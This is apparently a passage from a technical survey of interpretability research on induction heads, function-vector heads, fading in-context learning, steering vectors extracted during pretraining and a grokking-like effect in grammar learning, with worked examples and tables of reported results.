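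Olsson and colleagues found two exceptions they couldn't explain. In one six-layer model, a head without the induction pattern developed late in training, yet removing it had an effect similar to undoing the phase change. In another, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on in-context learning from removing the rest. Removing most ordinary heads also raised the in-context learning score, probably because it damaged the model's other ways of predicting a word and left more for in-context learning to contribute. A higher score after ablation therefore doesn't mean the model has improved.

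Another test replaces a head's attention pattern with an idealised one. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research did this in a two-layer model, in a replication published alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper. An exact previous-token pattern recovered 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, a rule of attending to exact matches and otherwise to the first token recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two consecutive tokens recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter of the head's effect on loss unexplained.

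The heads that perform induction can also change over a training run. Xu compared the heads that passed the selectivity threshold when induction first appeared with those that passed it at the end. In all three models, only about a third of the heads that were in either set were in both. These sets are small (three or four heads at the end), and in OLMo 1B the low overlap came entirely from new heads passing the threshold. In OLMoE, though, the two strongest early heads fell from selectivities of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. The date at which induction appears in such a model marks when the model gained the ability, but the heads responsible for it then may not be responsible later.

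Xu then removed groups of heads that had lost the induction pattern. Those that had become attention sinks no longer mattered for induction. Others now attended to earlier copies of the current token, and removing them still hurt induction, probably because finding the earlier copy is one step of the induction circuit. From attention patterns alone, both kinds of head would have seemed to no longer contribute.

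## Function-vector heads and in-context learning that fades

An induction head can copy a word from earlier in the prompt, but the answer to a prompt such as "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:" doesn't appear in the prompt. The model has to infer that the task is to name capitals, then recall Egypt's. In prompts like this, a few attention heads carry a compact representation of the task. Researchers identify these heads by their effect on the model's answers, because attention patterns don't reliably distinguish them from other heads.

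### How to make a function vector

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first ran GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on many prompts that paired words with their opposites, and averaged the hidden state at the last token in layer 12. They then added this average to the hidden state for a new word, without showing the model any examples. GPT-J produced the word's opposite 24.3% of the time.

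To get a stronger effect, they looked for the heads that carry the task.

1. For each head, they averaged its output at the last token over prompts that demonstrate task t. Call this average ā_t.
2. They shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and recorded the probability of the right answer y.
3. They ran the shuffled prompt p̃ again with the head's output replaced by ā_t. The head's score is the change in probability:

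P(y | p̃, head output = ā_t) − P(y | p̃)

For example, if the probability of "Cairo" rises from 0.05 to 0.09, the head scores 0.04 on that prompt. The best head in GPT-J scored about 0.053, averaged over tasks and prompts.

The function vector for a task is the sum of ā_t over the highest-scoring heads, which in GPT-J are ten of the 448 heads. Todd and colleagues added this vector to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way through the model's layers.

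| Model | No examples | No examples, plus vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These accuracies are averages over six tasks. They count only questions the model gets right with ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

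The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completes "The word 'daily' means" with "every day", but adding the English-to-French vector changes the completion to "tous les jours". The antonym vector does more than favour a list of likely answers. It gave 48.2% accuracy, while a substitute vector that favoured the same top 100 words gave 4.8%.

On prompts with examples, the ten heads in GPT-J attend mostly to the examples' answers, much as induction heads would. But only three have high prefix-matching scores on repeated random tokens (0.31, 0.49 and 0.56). A search based on prefix matching would miss most of the others and also pick up heads that have little effect on these tasks.

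### Two dates in Pythia

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In each model, they took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the rest. The scores are still correlated, and a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads.

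They also measured both scores at eight checkpoints for seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 (2 billion tokens) and function-vector heads at around step 16,000 (34 billion tokens). Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, while function-vector scores rose gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve around when induction heads appeared and, like the function-vector scores, kept rising.

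With so few checkpoints, both dates are approximate. The date for induction heads is also based on their attention, while the date for function-vector heads is based on their effect on the model's answer. If a model at step 1,000 can't yet produce the capital of Egypt, even a head that identifies the task perfectly will have a function-vector score close to zero. The later date for function-vector heads may therefore partly reflect when the rest of the model became able to do the tasks.

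*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) applies both scores to newer models with up to 3 billion parameters. It reselects the top 2% of heads at each checkpoint, so its curves could stay level even if different heads took over. Adding layers to the 3-billion-parameter model early in training disrupted both scores, which later recovered. The regular checkpoints in its main runs were too far apart to show when induction heads first formed.

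### Removing each kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt tested what the heads do by replacing their outputs with an average. Removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did. Some heads belonged to both groups, so the researchers repeated the test, sparing the top 2% of one group whenever they removed heads from the other. The results in the larger models were as follows.

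| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Gain in prediction from token 50 to token 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing top function-vector heads | Falls about as much as with random heads | Falls more |
| Function-vector heads, sparing top induction heads | Falls a lot | Falls less |

The last column is the in-context learning score that Olsson and colleagues used, which Yin and Steinhardt call the token-loss difference. Induction heads matter more by this measure, but function-vector heads matter more for few-shot accuracy. In the 70-million-parameter model, both kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, and the gap widened as models grew. The advantage of induction heads on the token-loss difference shrank with model size.

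The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because researchers select them for their effect on few-shot answers but select induction heads by how they attend to random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing the effect of removing them on 19 others. The result is good evidence that large models can do few-shot tasks without most of their induction heads, but it doesn't show whether the models needed those heads earlier in training.

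### Whether function-vector heads start as induction heads

Many heads that finished training as strong function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no final induction heads that had high function-vector scores earlier in training. They suggest that induction may help a model develop the more effective function-vector mechanism, which then replaces it.

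The one-way pattern is weaker evidence than it seems. Function-vector scores were low in every head until about step 16,000, long after induction heads had formed, so heads had little opportunity to change from function-vector heads into induction heads. The proposal also doesn't explain the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout.

Another possible explanation that Yin and Steinhardt consider is that these heads perform induction along with something else. Their induction scores would then fall because their attention is divided among more tasks, even if they never stop performing induction. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance a lot, which is evidence against this explanation. A third possibility is that both kinds of head build on the same earlier components, so the same heads can readily become either.

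Checkpoints alone can't settle this, so Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) changed the training in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models with Pythia's settings for 19,900 steps. One was a standard model. For the other, they left a token out of the loss whenever it completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the text. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss and removed most of the incentive to copy.

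| | Standard model | Reduced copying |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with prefix-matching scores above 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Repeating random tokens at step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Few-shot accuracy, 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Few-shot accuracy, right answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The 34 tasks require answers that the model can't copy from the question, such as capitals and translations. Both models began to learn them at similar times, and the second model still developed function-vector heads that mattered for its answers. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens repeated random sequences 93.5% of the time at step 5,000, so learning from fewer tokens doesn't explain the loss of copying.

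Function-vector heads can therefore form without the usual burst of induction heads. A weaker version of the proposal could still be true, since some induction remained and individual heads may change roles in ordinary training. The main results also come from one run of each kind, though two further runs and a larger pair of models showed similar trends.

### In-context learning that disappears

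Few-shot accuracy in Pythia kept improving to the end of training, but in smaller experiments in-context learning can appear and then fade. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on handwritten characters from 1,600 classes, with 20 images per class. A prompt contained eight labelled images followed by an image to classify. Three of the eight came from the same class as the last image.

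Each class kept the same label throughout training, so a network could copy the label from the prompt or memorise it. To measure in-context learning, the researchers randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two classes in each test prompt. Memorised labels don't help on this test, and random guessing is right 50% of the time.

Accuracy on this test rose and then slowly declined, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, so in-context learning had looked permanent. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

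Making the networks deeper had no consistent effect on the decline. More classes slowed it, and so did making some classes moderately more common than others. In-context learning never appeared when the distribution was very uneven. Penalising large weights seemed to prevent the decline over the periods tested, which suggests that in-context learning needed smaller weights than memorising did. The paper describes the decline as in a sense the opposite of grokking, because the network moves from a more general solution to a less general one.

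They didn't train any large language models. They suggest that nobody may have reported a decline in such models because text has a huge vocabulary and a very uneven distribution of words, both of which would delay it. Whether a decline would appear with much longer training is an open question.

### Two strategies that share a layer

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the decline in a network small enough to analyze in detail, with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Each prompt contained two labelled characters and a third to classify, which always belonged to the same class as one of the first two.

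The network ended up using its memory of each class's label only to choose between the two labels in the prompt. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning. If characters X, Y and Z have the labels 24, 25 and 26 in training, four kinds of prompt distinguish the strategies.

| Prompt | In-context learning | Context-constrained memory |
|---|---|---|
| Training: X 24, Y 25, X ? | 24 | 24 |
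| New labels: X 0, Y 1, X ? | 0 | Guesses |
| Right label, wrong character: Y 24, Z 26, X ? | Guesses | 24 |
| Swapped labels: X 25, Y 24, X ? | 25 | 24 |

When the labels in the prompt were swapped, the network at first gave the labels shown in the prompt and later gave the ones it had memorized in training. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, as the balance shifted from the first to the second.

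The second layer behaves almost the same way in both strategies, attending to a label and copying it to the output. The first layer determines which label it copies. During in-context learning, first-layer heads attend from each label to the character before it, as in an ordinary induction circuit. Later in training, they attend from each label to itself, so the second layer can match the final character to its training label.

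Swapping weights between checkpoints supported this account. When the researchers gave every checkpoint the final version of the second layer, each checkpoint's behaviour hardly changed, except at the very start of training. When they fixed the first layer at one checkpoint's version, the model kept behaving as it had at that checkpoint, even as the second layer changed.

On training prompts, a second-layer head attends to the same label under both strategies. A researcher who tracked its attention only on those prompts would conclude that the induction head was intact, even after the network had switched to memorised labels. Prompts with swapped labels reveal the switch, because the head's attention on them moves from one label to the other.

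### How they showed cooperation and competition

To test whether the two strategies help each other, Singh and colleagues trained a network on prompts with random labels, where only in-context learning works. It got stuck on a long plateau, but learned quickly when they supplied the second layer and output weights from the end of the standard run. Those weights might have kept something from the earlier period of in-context learning, so they also trained a network on prompts that only context-constrained memory could solve. That network's second layer helped too, but only if they took it from between roughly 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. The layer was too undeveloped before then and probably too specialised afterwards.

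To test for competition, they continued training checkpoints from the memory-only run on the standard prompts. Early checkpoints developed in-context learning temporarily, but late ones never did. In-context learning would do little to improve a network that has already formed the memory strategy.

They summarised this in a small mathematical model, with the loss

(‖a\*b\*c\* − abc‖² + μ) × ‖d\*b\*c\* − dbc‖² + α‖ad‖²

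Each letter is a vector, a star marks a vector's target value, and products such as abc are tensor products. The vector a stands for the first-layer component of in-context learning, and d stands for the first-layer component of memory. Both strategies share b and c. The last term penalises having both a and d. The vector a is faster to learn because it has only 20 numbers, while d has 160. If μ is above zero, only the memory strategy can bring the loss to zero. In simulations with μ = 0.1, a approached its target and then shrank as d developed, whereas a remained when μ = 0.

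This suggested that in-context learning would last if it were as accurate as memory. In the standard task, in-context learning requires matching two different drawings of the same character, which is harder than using a fixed label. The researchers therefore made the matching image in the prompt identical to the final one. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer network. It also showed no sign of declining in the 12-layer transformer, although in-context learning on the standard task hadn't fully faded there by the end of the run either.

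The change worked as predicted, which strongly supports the account in this network, though the account may not extend to others. When Singh and colleagues added MLPs and used fewer images per class, in-context learning faded and then came back, so even a complete decline may not be permanent.

### Fading without circuits

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, show that a similar rise and fall can occur without any circuits. In their task, each prompt gives several noisy examples of y = β · x and asks for y at a new x. The training prompts use only T different values of β. The predictor with the lowest training error averages the answers from these known tasks, giving task t the weight

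exp(−(squared error of task t on the examples) / 2ε²)

where ε is the size of the noise. With two known tasks, errors of 0.5 and 1.5 and ε = 0.5, the weights are 88% and 12%. This predictor treats every new task as a mixture of old ones. Ridge regression on the prompt's examples does better on new tasks.

The researchers fitted kernel regression, which has fixed features and no attention heads. As the number of training prompts increased, it learned simple polynomial parts of the memorising predictor before complicated ones. Once it had learned the parts up to degree three, it was close to ridge regression and did well on new tasks. Learning the higher-degree parts then pulled its answers toward the training tasks, so it generalised before it memorised. The theory also partly held in transformers, which memorised much later when the researchers removed the complicated statistics from the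 training tasks without changing the number of tasks.

The support for the circuit account in the two-layer network therefore comes from the weight swaps. A fading curve is not evidence of competing circuits, just as a grokking curve is not evidence of new features. Both accounts may be right about different systems, and *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports further evidence of a race between circuits. When the learning of a generalising circuit was slowed, the transformer needed more training tasks to generalise instead of memorising. The number of tasks also affects whether fading occurs. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found immediate memorisation with few tasks, fading with a moderate number, and generalisation that often lasted with many.

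### One score, several mechanisms

Şahin and colleagues also found that the token-loss difference rose suddenly in their standard model and worsened in the model with reduced copying, even though both could do few-shot tasks. When they counted only tokens that copying couldn't predict, the sudden rise disappeared and the two models' scores were statistically indistinguishable. The sudden rise in the usual score therefore mostly shows when copying starts.

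Few-shot accuracy can also reflect a mix of mechanisms. When classifying texts as positive or negative, the standard model scored 64.6%, but only 2.7% when all five examples in the prompt had the label opposite to the correct answer. Such prompts are misleading, but the drop shows how much the model relied on labels it had just seen.

Even copying involves more than one mechanism. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes heads that copy whole words by meaning and work alongside ordinary induction heads. With the ordinary induction heads removed, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

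A model can also copy without the usual attention pattern. In another experiment, Şahin and colleagues penalised prefix matching during training. This lowered the model's prefix-matching scores, but it still learned to repeat random sequences by attending one position away from the usual place. A researcher who looked only at those scores would have thought that the model had barely learned to copy.

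## Steering vectors extracted during pretraining

A function vector makes a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. Researchers use a similar method for broader traits, such as anger or a tendency to flatter. They average a model's hidden states over text that shows the trait and subtract the average over text that doesn't. The result is a steering vector, which they add to the hidden states while the model writes. If this shifts the text toward the trait, the later layers respond to the vector, which a probe can't show.

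Two studies have tracked when steering starts to work during pretraining. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, found that steering toward anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found working vectors for traits such as "evil" within the first 0.22% of training. Much of the gap may come from how each team computed its vectors and how strongly it applied them.

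### The difference between two averages

Take n inputs that show a trait, with hidden states h_i⁺ at some layer, and n inputs that don't, with hidden states h_i⁻. The mean-difference vector is

v = (1/n) Σ h_i⁺ − (1/n) Σ h_i⁻

Suppose three angry sentences have the hidden states (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), and three calm ones have (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 2), so their difference is v = (3, 0). The second coordinate varies from sentence to sentence, but this variation cancels out because both groups have the same average. Differences that consistently accompany the trait remain, so if the angry sentences are also shorter, v will partly encode length.

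A linear probe fitted to the same hidden states can find a different direction, because it accounts for the spread of the points as well as their averages. The master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) illustrates a case where two classes overlap heavily along v but are well separated along another direction. For example, suppose the class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and both clusters stretch along the diagonal, with a standard deviation of 5 along it and 0.2 across it. Classifying the points by their position along v gives 61% accuracy, while the best linear classifier gets more than 99.9%. At a checkpoint like this, a probe would succeed but the steering vector might have little effect.

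### How hard to push

The simplest intervention adds a push of fixed length c in the direction of v:

h′ = h + c v / ‖v‖

The effect of adding a steering vector v to a hidden state h depends on the norm, or length, of h. Suppose v is at right angles to h and the typical norm of h grows from 10 to 100 during training.

| Typical norm | Fixed push of 40 | Push of half the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 times the norm, turns h by 76° | 0.5 times the norm, turns h by 27° |
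| 100 | 0.4 times the norm, turns h by 22° | 0.5 times the norm, turns h by 27° |

A push of 40 overwhelms the rest of the hidden state at the early checkpoint, and the model will probably write nonsense. The same push is mild at the later checkpoint. A researcher who used 40 throughout might conclude that the trait had become steerable, when only the norm had changed. Shrinking norms could cause the same mistake by making a push that was too weak strong enough to work.

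Norms in OLMo 3 do vary a lot, especially early in training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore scale the push to the model they are steering:

h′ = h + c μ v / ‖v‖

Here μ is the average norm of the hidden states at that layer, so at c = 0.5 the added vector is always half as long as a typical hidden state.

This removes the difference in length, but later layers may still become more or less sensitive to a steering vector of the same relative size. In Apertus 8B, which the team used to replicate their results, steering early checkpoints toward evil with c = 0.5 made the text incoherent. They used c = 0.2 for checkpoints up to 4.2 trillion tokens and 0.5 for later ones, so effect strengths before and after that point aren't comparable.

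### Anger in CrystalCoder

She and colleagues studied CrystalCoder, a model with 7 billion parameters, at checkpoints 15,000 steps apart. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on dialogue, because the base checkpoints couldn't hold a conversation. In their example, a base model responded to an insult with news of a band's latest album.

To find a direction for anger, they paired short scenarios that would make someone angry with scenarios that would evoke other emotions. Each prompt ended by asking for the intensity of the emotion, and they recorded the hidden state at the last token. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, to the differences between the paired hidden states. They multiplied the resulting vector by 40 and added it in each of the top ten layers. ChatGPT scored the anger in the output relative to a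 steered response from the final chat model, which counted as 10.

Steering toward anger had little effect until about 68% of the way through training, after which the effect grew rapidly. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later, and the results for them were still inconclusive at the end of training. Before steering toward anger worked, the model could already express anger when prompted, so the researchers describe steerability as a separate ability. They suggest that it requires a concept to be both present and linearly separable in the hidden states.

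They have some direct evidence that the early vectors were poor. Early in training, the first principal component explained about as much of the variation as each of the next few, so PCA had found no clearly dominant direction. The first component's share grew as training went on. They also report that the vector's inner product with the hidden states of test prompts looked like noise before 48% of training and was high in the upper layers after 68%. This result is harder to interpret, because an inner product also grows when the hidden states have larger norms.

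PCA can miss a trait that a mean difference would find. Suppose the differences for four pairs are (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 2) and (3, −2). Their mean is (3, 0), but they vary only in the second coordinate. Standard PCA subtracts the mean first, so it would return (0, 1), which is unrelated to the trait. She and colleagues say that mean-difference vectors can give inner products similar to those from their own vectors, so this may not have mattered much in practice. They didn't compare how well the two kinds of vector steer.

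They also tried to steer checkpoints toward correct answers on four multiple-choice tests of reasoning and reading. Steering lowered accuracy early in training and raised it later, and on two of the tests it helped only at the final checkpoint. Steering that was too strong for the early checkpoints' hidden states could produce the same pattern.

### Personas in OLMo 3

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied four traits in 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, without fine-tuning them: evil, sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear), impolite and humorous. Each prompt described a character called Alex, who had either the trait or its opposite, and then began a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet. The checkpoint generated the rest, up to 64 tokens.

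GPT-4.1-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 50 on both. They averaged the hidden states over the generated tokens and used the difference between the two groups' averages as the steering vector. To test the vector, they steered the same checkpoint on 20 new situations that didn't mention the trait and measured how much the trait score rose.

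Steering first worked at about 13 billion tokens, or step 3,000. The effect for evil was already close to its maximum then, while humour had barely become steerable by the end of pretraining. At step 5,000, the unsteered model continued the opening "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business" by writing that Alex would produce things nobody else could. With the evil vector, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them. The judge scored this answer 89.5 for evil and 61.6 for coherence.

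Random vectors of the same length and vectors computed after shuffling the labels on the continuations had almost no effect. The real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of these controls. This is good evidence that the real vectors carried information about the traits, even at this early stage.

The estimate that the directions formed by 13 billion tokens is less certain as a starting point, because the researchers couldn't compute vectors from earlier checkpoints, where the text was incoherent or didn't express the trait. They acknowledge that the directions may have formed before the model could write well enough to reveal them. Running ready-made text through every checkpoint would avoid this problem, but the vector might then reflect particular words rather than a trait. Judging the steered output would still require a model that writes coherently.

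Once the model could produce some usable text, further improvements in its writing didn't make steering stronger. Vectors from checkpoints where few continuations passed the trait threshold could steer as well as later ones. The Apertus checkpoints can't be used to determine when persona vectors first start to work, because the vectors already worked at the first available checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens (1.4% of training).

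### Why the two dates differ

| | CrystalCoder study | OLMo 3 study |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 7 billion |
| Reported start | Anger, about 68% of training | Most traits, 0.22% of training |
| Approximate tokens | 630 billion | 13 billion |
| Checkpoints | Fine-tuned on dialogue | Used as saved |
| Text for extraction | Scenarios written by ChatGPT | The checkpoint's own continuations |
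| Hidden states | Last token of the prompt | Average over generated tokens |
| Direction | First principal component | Mean difference |
| Push | Fixed at 40, in ten layers | 0.3 or 0.5 times the typical norm, in one layer |
| Judge's scale | Relative to the steered chat model | 0 to 100, compared with no steering |

The figure of 630 billion tokens is an estimate that assumes the percentages count from the beginning of pretraining. It is based on CrystalCoder's batch size and checkpoint spacing, which imply that the series covers about 214,000 steps and 0.93 trillion tokens. In tokens, the two starting points differ by a factor of about 50 instead of 300. Widely spaced checkpoints can't explain the remaining gap, since the first CrystalCoder checkpoint would come at about 65 billion tokens, long before the reported starting point.

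Neither study tested why the two dates differ, so any explanation is an inference. A difference in the quality of the vectors is a strong candidate. A weak model may not represent the emotion clearly at the last token of an unfamiliar question, and PCA may then return mostly noise. The OLMo 3 method reduces noise by using only text that a judge has accepted as expressing the trait and by averaging over many tokens.

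Scale is another possible explanation. She and colleagues found that the best coefficient was about 10 for CrystalCoder and 3 for Amber, another 7-billion-parameter model, but didn't investigate whether the scale of the models' hidden states caused the difference. They also say they used 40 in all their experiments, which is hard to reconcile with a best value of 10. If the vectors in the ten layers point in similar directions, their effects add up, which would make any mismatch in scale worse.

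The fine-tuning may have mattered too, though it's unclear in which direction. Training on polite dialogue might make a model harder to steer toward anger, but when Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered post-trained versions of OLMo 3, only the impolite vector had a weaker effect after supervised fine-tuning, and the evil vector's effect had grown. Anger and evil are also different traits, and the two models learned from different data.

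The late date for steering toward anger shows only when one method began to work on one series of checkpoints, so it is weak evidence that language models in general become steerable late. Running both methods on the same checkpoints, with the steering vectors scaled to the norm, would show how much of the gap comes from the methods.

### Early vectors in the finished chat model

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also added vectors from early checkpoints to the final chat version of OLMo 3. These vectors steered the model, although later ones generally had a larger effect. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining.

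A cosine of 0.3 is still far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Adding an early vector of length 1 moves the hidden state by 0.3 along the final vector and by 0.95 perpendicular to it. The small shared part might be enough to explain the steering, or the perpendicular part might contribute as well. Steering with only the perpendicular part would distinguish these possibilities.

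Vectors for the same trait can also differ within a single checkpoint. The researchers computed evil vectors from three kinds of text: descriptions of a character, dialogues and stories. The pairwise cosines were all below 0.5, yet each vector worked on the other kinds of text. Replacing the judge model changed the vectors much less, with cosines of at least 0.93. Several distinct directions can evidently produce text that a judge model rates as evil, so a low cosine between checkpoints doesn't mean the early vector failed to capture the trait.

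The meaning of the traits also shifted over time. Early in training, sadism became more common in the continuations used to compute the evil vector. In the sycophancy continuations, failing to address a problematic view directly became less common, except in Apertus. Even with identical prompts, the evil vectors at 13 billion tokens and at the end of pretraining are computed from somewhat different text.

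The researchers conclude that post-training inherits these directions from pretraining instead of building new ones. The transfer shows that the chat model still responds to the early directions, but not that it uses them without steering. The researchers also chose new coefficients for the chat models. In Apertus, which was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, evil vectors extracted before the 13-trillion-token point had almost no effect on the chat version, so the result is less general than the OLMo 3 experiments alone suggest.

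### When steering fails

Average effects can hide many failures. If steering raises a trait score by 3 points on 60% of inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other 40%, the average still rises by 1. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked for such failures in two chat models, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured the trait as

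m = logit(answer that shows the trait) − logit(other answer)

and defined steerability as the slope of m as the push goes from strongly negative to strongly positive. In several question sets, the slope was negative for almost half of the inputs, so steering pushed the model away from the trait.

Some of this came from the format of the questions. Although the researchers had balanced how often the trait matched "A" or "B", and "Yes" or "No", when they computed the vectors, steering still worked better for some letters or words than for others, and which ones varied between question sets. Changing the instructions in the prompt usually reduced the effect somewhat and sometimes removed it. The same traits tended to be steerable in both models, so the choice of trait and questions mattered more than the choice of model. That makes it even harder to compare the dates for anger and evil.

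Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found similar problems in one of these models, Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of inputs overall, and on 3% to 50% of inputs in individual question sets. They also computed vectors from the same questions using seven types of prompt. The cosine similarities between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no prompt type produced clearly better steering than the others.

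They found that steering worked less well on question sets where the individual differences h_i⁺ − h_i⁻ varied more in direction, and on those where the two classes overlapped along v. Researchers can measure both before steering. To illustrate the variation in direction, the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) average to (1, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.98 with that average. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same average, but their cosines with it are only 0.32.

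Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, combine the strength and scatter of the signal in one ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of h⁺ + total variance of h⁻)

Across six chat models and 38 question sets, this signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76. It predicted steerability better than manifold capacity did, the measure of separability that rises as the critical dimension falls. In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio was high when v pointed close to that direction. The evidence from language models is correlational and covers only multiple-choice questions.

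The ratio could be useful for comparing checkpoints because it doesn't depend on scale. If every hidden state becomes ten times as long, its numerator and denominator both grow a hundredfold. A low ratio early in training would suggest that the vector was poor. A high ratio with no steering effect would suggest that the problem was the steering strength or the later layers. Nobody has yet shown that the correlation holds across the checkpoints of a single model.

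Even successful steering may not be specific to the concept. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares function vectors with other directions of the same length. In a Llama model, the correct vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, while four comparison directions had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the correct vector scored 0.54, but three structured comparison vectors scored 0.61 to 0.67. A random direction scored only 0.18, so a random control alone would have made the correct vector look specific. The OLMo 3 study used random directions and shuffled labels as controls, which leaves open whether the impolite vector, for example, would also raise scores for evil.

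The problems extend to other steering methods. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors and two other methods on up to 36 models, and many of the models showed no improvement.

### Delayed generalisation in grammar

Researchers can also use mean-difference vectors to measure a model without steering it. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, where they looked for something like grokking in ordinary pretraining. Pretraining has no separate training and test questions, so they created a substitute by checking which phrases had appeared in the training text.

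They trained small language models for 2,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100. To test grammar, they used pairs of sentences that differ by a word or so, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model got a pair right if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. A pair counted as exposed if either "this sketch" or "this sketches" appeared verbatim in the training text. Otherwise it counted as unexposed, though the model had probably seen the same rule applied to other words.

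The main experiments used three training runs of a model with 60 million parameters. The lag is the number of steps between exposed pairs reaching 80% accuracy and unexposed pairs reaching it.

| Correct phrase (incorrect version) | Lag, range across runs | Unexposed pairs reach 80%, median step | Largest rise in attention to the relevant word |
|---|---|---|---|
| this sketch (this sketches) | 100–500 | 700 | about 0.8 |
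| Paula references (Paula reference) | 300–500 | 600 | 0.35 |
| students perform (student perform) | 300–900 | 800 | about 0.6 |
| The mushroom went (The mushroom gone) | 500–600 | 1,000 | 0.35 |
| There is soon to (There is willing to) | 400–500 | 1,100 | 0.61 |

To check whether a random division of the pairs would produce such a lag, the researchers ran a permutation test. They reassigned the pairs at random 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes fixed, and counted how many times (c) the random lag was at least as long as the real one. The p-value is (c + 1)/1,001, so it is about 0.001 if no random division produces a lag that long. All five types of grammar in the table had p-values below 0.05 in at least two runs.

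However, the researchers only included types that showed this result, and a sixth type that met their other criteria showed no lag. The test also can't rule out that exposed pairs are easier for other reasons. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain words that are more common, which a model learns sooner. A phrase also counted as exposed if it appeared at any time in the 2,000 steps, even after the model had started getting the pair right. Comparing exposed and unexposed phrases with equally common words would be a stronger test.

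The lags are also short compared with classical grokking, where test accuracy can take a thousand times as long to rise as training accuracy. The change was fairly gradual. For pairs like "this sketch", the average log-probability advantage of the correct sentence rose from −1.87 at step 100 to 0.57 at step 600 and 3.12 at step 2,000. The training loss fell smoothly and did not show when each type of grammar improved.

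For most types of grammar, the smallest model (35 million parameters) reached 80% on unexposed pairs sooner than the largest (130 million). The researchers suggest that limited capacity may force a small model to find general patterns earlier. But the largest model had half the learning rate, which could explain the difference by itself.

### What changed inside the grammar models

For each pair, Muckatira and colleagues subtracted the ungrammatical sentence's hidden state from the grammatical sentence's, taking both from the last layer at the last word. They averaged these differences over exposed pairs and used the resulting vector to score unexposed sentences. They then measured how often a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one, so 50% means the vector does no better than chance.

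Separation generally improved during training, but it didn't follow accuracy closely. Irregular past forms were separable well before the model reached 80% accuracy. Pairs like "students perform" stayed closer to chance, even though the model learned to choose the right sentence. Using this vector alone to estimate when the model learned each type would therefore give too early a date for irregular past forms and make pairs like "students perform" seem barely learned.

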